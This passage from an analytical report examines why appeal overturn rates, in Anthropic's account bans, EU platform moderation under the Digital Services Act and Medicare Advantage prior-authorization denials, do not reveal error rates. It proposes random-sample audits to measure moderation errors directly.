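In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic counts accounts, and one spammer may own thousands of them, so the table doesn't show how many people lost access. A ban and its appeal may also be counted in different periods, such as when someone banned in late June appeals in July.

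Anthropic published the figures without explaining the rise. There are several possible causes:

- More customers. Claude's paid subscribers more than doubled in early 2026, according to card data in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026). Growth alone would bring more bans, but it wouldn't make a larger share of appeals succeed.
- Stricter enforcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that tighter restrictions on rule-breaking customers could slow its growth. Stricter rules tend to catch more borderline cases.
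- Identity checks. Anthropic was introducing these in April 2026, according to a saved copy of its help page, Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). If failed checks led to bans, many owners could have won an appeal by sending a valid document.
- Organised abuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes fraud and distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers. Closing large groups of accounts to stop such schemes could also catch innocent customers who resemble them.
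- A faulty detector. A software bug at Meta more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A similar fault at Anthropic would produce many wrongful bans and many easy appeals, but there is no evidence that one occurred.
- A change in the appeal process. If reviewers became more careful or more lenient, the overturn rate could rise while the bans stayed as accurate as before.

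Two other explanations look weak. Anthropic added breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported countries to its stated grounds for bans, but that change was already in the January 2026 edition, when the overturn rate was 3.3 percent. Its new classifier for child abuse images accounted for only 2,018 reports to the American clearing house for such material.

新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, takes the low overturn rate as evidence that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one guilty one. But a low rate doesn't show this, since a company that made no mistakes would have an overturn rate of zero. The figures also don't show that the 99.6 percent of bans that stood were right, since about 11 million of them stood because nobody appealed.

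Comparing companies' appeal figures doesn't reveal much about wrong decisions either. Apple reversed 8 of 370 account terminations on appeal, or about 2 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*). Apple may have terminated accounts more accurately than Anthropic, or it may have been harder to persuade.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

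Suppose that a share e of all bans is wrong. Wrongly banned people appeal with probability a₁, and their appeals succeed with probability s₁. For rightly banned people, the two probabilities are a₀ and s₀. The share of all bans that the operator reverses is then

e · a₁ · s₁ + (1 − e) · a₀ · s₀.

Bans overturned on appeal include both wrongful bans and bans of rule-breakers who persuade reviewers to reinstate them. Anthropic's figures give only the combined total, 0.37 percent, so estimating the rate of wrongful bans requires further assumptions.

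If no rule-breaker wins an appeal (s₀ = 0) and reviewers accept 80 percent of the appeals they should accept (s₁ = 0.8), the 42,000 reversals came from 52,500 wrongly banned account holders who appealed. The total number wrongly banned would then be 105,000 (about 0.9 percent of bans) if half of them appealed, or 525,000 (about 4.6 percent) if only a tenth did.

| Share of the wrongly banned who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
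|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 525,000 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 1,050,000 | 9.2% |
| 3.5% | 80% | 1,500,000 | 13% |

The four rows are illustrations, not estimates of Anthropic's error rate. They all fit the published counts equally well, although the last has 14 times as many wrongful bans as the first. The wrongful-ban figures would be lower if some rule-breakers won their appeals. In the second row, if 2 percent of rule-breakers' appeals succeeded, the share of wrongful bans would fall from 4.6 to 3.8 percent.

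The last row assumes that innocent and guilty people are equally likely to appeal. If that were true and reviewers never made mistakes, the overturn rate would equal the error rate. Neither assumption is realistic. An innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a fraudster who can open another account, but may also give up after reading a vague notice or failing to find the appeal form.

The same formula shows why the jump in the overturn rate is hard to interpret. Bans may have become less accurate, or wrongly banned people may have become about three times as likely to appeal. If only a percent or two of banned people were banned wrongly, their additional appeals would barely raise the overall appeal rate.

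An error rate averaged over all accounts can also hide a higher rate among ordinary customers. Suppose spammers had created 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts in bulk, and all of those bans were right. The 105,000 wrongful bans in the first row would then fall among the other 1.4 million accounts, where the error rate would be 7.5 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

### Complaints to platforms in the EU

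The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers far more appeals. Over two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

The 30 percent figure covers only decisions that users challenged, so it doesn't show that 30 percent of all the platforms' decisions were wrong. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta, and 35 percent of the challenges succeeded. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* wrongly concludes from this that the two companies got more than a third of their decisions wrong.

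More detailed figures exist for the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that platforms reported in different formats and categories before then. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the first reports in the common format. Very large platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints and had fully or partly reversed 39.1 percent of the decisions.

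| Service | Complaints | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

The Commission's total is about 41 million complaints per half-year, so the size of Maynard's count is plausible. The difference between 30 and 39 percent could reflect a real change, or it could come from how each calculation treats missing outcomes. Maynard leaves out Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes. If Google Search reversed nothing, the overall rate would be 28 percent, and if it reversed everything, 56 percent. Maynard's online dashboard treats empty cells in the reports as zero or not applicable, so a careless reader could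 mistake missing outcomes for zero reversals.

TikTok, Facebook and Instagram reported about 486 million actions under their own rules in that half-year, according to figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. Users filed 30.7 million complaints, and the platforms reversed about 12.6 million decisions. The reversals equal 41 percent of complaints but only 2.6 percent of actions. The 2.6 percent is approximate because people can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported.

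The differences in overturn rates between services probably depend more on who complains than on who makes mistakes. A seller whose listing SHEIN removed for a missing document may supply it and get the listing back, although the removal was correct at the time. YouTube, at the other extreme, suspended about 1.5 million users for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. If many of its complaints really were baseless, one would expect a low overturn rate.

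TikTok and YouTube rank in opposite order depending on whether they are judged by overturn rate or by their own accuracy figures. Trujillo and colleagues list the precision that each platform reported for its automated moderation, meaning the share of actions that were correct. TikTok reported 97.6 percent, with an overturn rate of 46 percent. YouTube reported 86 percent for users' posts, with an overturn rate of 10 percent.

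TikTok's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 2.4 percent of its 258.7 million reported actions were wrong, it made about 6.2 million mistakes, yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions. Complaints about posts left online may explain part of the gap, and mistakes by human moderators, whom the precision figure doesn't cover, may explain some of it too. TikTok may also have overstated its precision, or it may restore some posts without deciding that the removal was wrong.

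Few users take a dispute further. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes that reached independent settlement bodies in the half-year. The bodies decided 7,770 of these, 85.5 percent of them against the platform. Stronger cases may be more likely to get that far, and the figure probably also includes default decisions against platforms that sent no evidence. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of one body's rulings overturned the platform's decision, a figure that includes default decisions.

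### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

American health insurers show a very different pattern from Anthropic's. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Doctors must get the insurer's approval before providing many expensive treatments, which is called *prior authorization*. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

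The insurers therefore reversed some 380,000 denials, or about 9.3 percent of the total, which is 25 times Anthropic's share. If 90 percent of justified appeals succeed and no others do, then 21 percent of the denials were wrong if half of the wrongly refused patients appealed, and 52 percent were wrong if only a fifth did.

KFF notes that a successful appeal may indicate that the first request lacked a required document. In that case, the insurer may have judged the file correctly and still denied treatment the patient needed. An insurer testing its reviewers would not count this denial as wrong, but one measuring how many patients went without necessary care would have to.

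KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the latest figures. In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate hasn't necessarily fallen since 2024, because the 2025 figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests. The new rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so readers can't calculate what share of all denials the insurers reversed in 2025.

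Overturn rates were lower in two other programmes than in Medicare Advantage, at 47 percent for Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 percent for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. This may be because Medicare Advantage has a stricter appeal process, in which any appeal an insurer rejects automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely the first time someone appeals. A high overturn rate can therefore be partly a sign that appeals work.

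Denial rates are also easy to misread. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance each issued about 13 denials for every 100 members. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance 4.2 percent, because Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine treatments that it almost always approves.

### Which of these decisions software made

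KFF says that insurers use AI when reviewing requests, and that this and other technology probably helps explain why the median response time is only about a day. But the insurers don't report which of the 4.1 million denials involved AI, so outsiders can't tell. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require them to report how many requests they approved or denied using such technology. The public learned what the software did in Cigna's 300,000 denials only because journalists obtained internal records.

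Automated analysis probably contributed to most of Anthropic's bans. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers and software that compares uploaded images with known abuse material. Anthropic doesn't publish how many bans these tools imposed alone, how many an employee confirmed first, or how the two groups' overturn rates compare.

TikTok labelled 91 percent of its entries in the EU's public database as fully automated, so many of the decisions it reversed must have been automated. But the common reports list appeals and automated actions in separate tables, so readers can't calculate an overturn rate for automated decisions. Facebook and Instagram marked no entries as fully automated, so their labels don't support a similar inference about the decisions they reversed.

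### How to measure errors directly

An operator could estimate its error rate by rechecking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. About 43 of every 1,000 unappealed bans would be wrong in the example where a tenth of the wrongly banned appealed, and about five in the example where half did. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish the two cases. At ten minutes per decision, rechecking it would take 167 hours, or about a month's work for one employee. Anthropic handled 398,000 appeals in half a year, so the extra work would be minor.

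Meta already rechecks samples of the posts it has acted on to measure its precision. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people sometimes label the same item, and a third settles disagreements. The measurement covers most of Meta's enforcement actions and doesn't depend on who appeals. But Meta publishes only one average for each platform, so the owner of a closed account can't tell from it how often account bans are mistaken.

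The choice of denominator can make the same result look much better. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content on its platforms. It removed less than 1 percent of content overall, so one removal in ten could have been a mistake. In a more extreme example, Facebook's EU report lists 100 percent accuracy but 96 percent precision for automated moderation. Accuracy also counts the harmless posts that the software correctly left alone, and there are so many of these that the figure rounds to 100 percent despite the mistakes.

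Rechecking needs more than one reviewer when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bans are wrong and a reviewer misjudges 5 percent of cases. The reviewer will find nine or ten of the wrongful bans but will also call about 50 correct bans wrong, so the error rate will seem to be 5.9 percent when it is 1 percent. If two people judge each case separately and a third decides when they disagree, the estimate falls to about 1.7 percent, provided their mistakes are independent.

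The reviewers should also not know the first decision, so the sample has to include accounts that the operator never banned. Including them is also the only way to find accounts that the operator should have banned but didn't.

The software can still treat one group badly without the overall figure showing it. If 1 percent of users write in Slovak, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, too few to measure how the software treats that group. The operator has to draw a separate sample for each language or type of violation it wants to measure. EU rules require the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only four of the eight social media platforms they studied did so, and X covered just seven of the 24 official languages.

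Ideally, someone other than the operator should choose the sample, since the operator has an interest in finding few mistakes. The largest platforms in the EU already need an independent audit every year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. An auditor could select the cases and hire the reviewers, and the platform could supply the files.

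Finally, operators should count errors separately for decisions that software made alone and decisions that a person checked. Comparing the two error rates could still mislead if the groups contain different kinds of cases, as they may have in Michigan. A company that sends only its hardest cases to people might see a higher error rate in the human decisions even if its reviewers are better than the software at every type of case.

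A fair comparison between reviewers and software requires random assignment. The operator could send a random tenth of its flagged cases to reviewers, let the software decide the rest, and have auditors check samples from both groups without knowing which was which. This would be reasonable for a one-day posting restriction but much harder to justify when the decision affects a driver's only source of income. In those cases, a person could make the decision while the software records what it would have decided.
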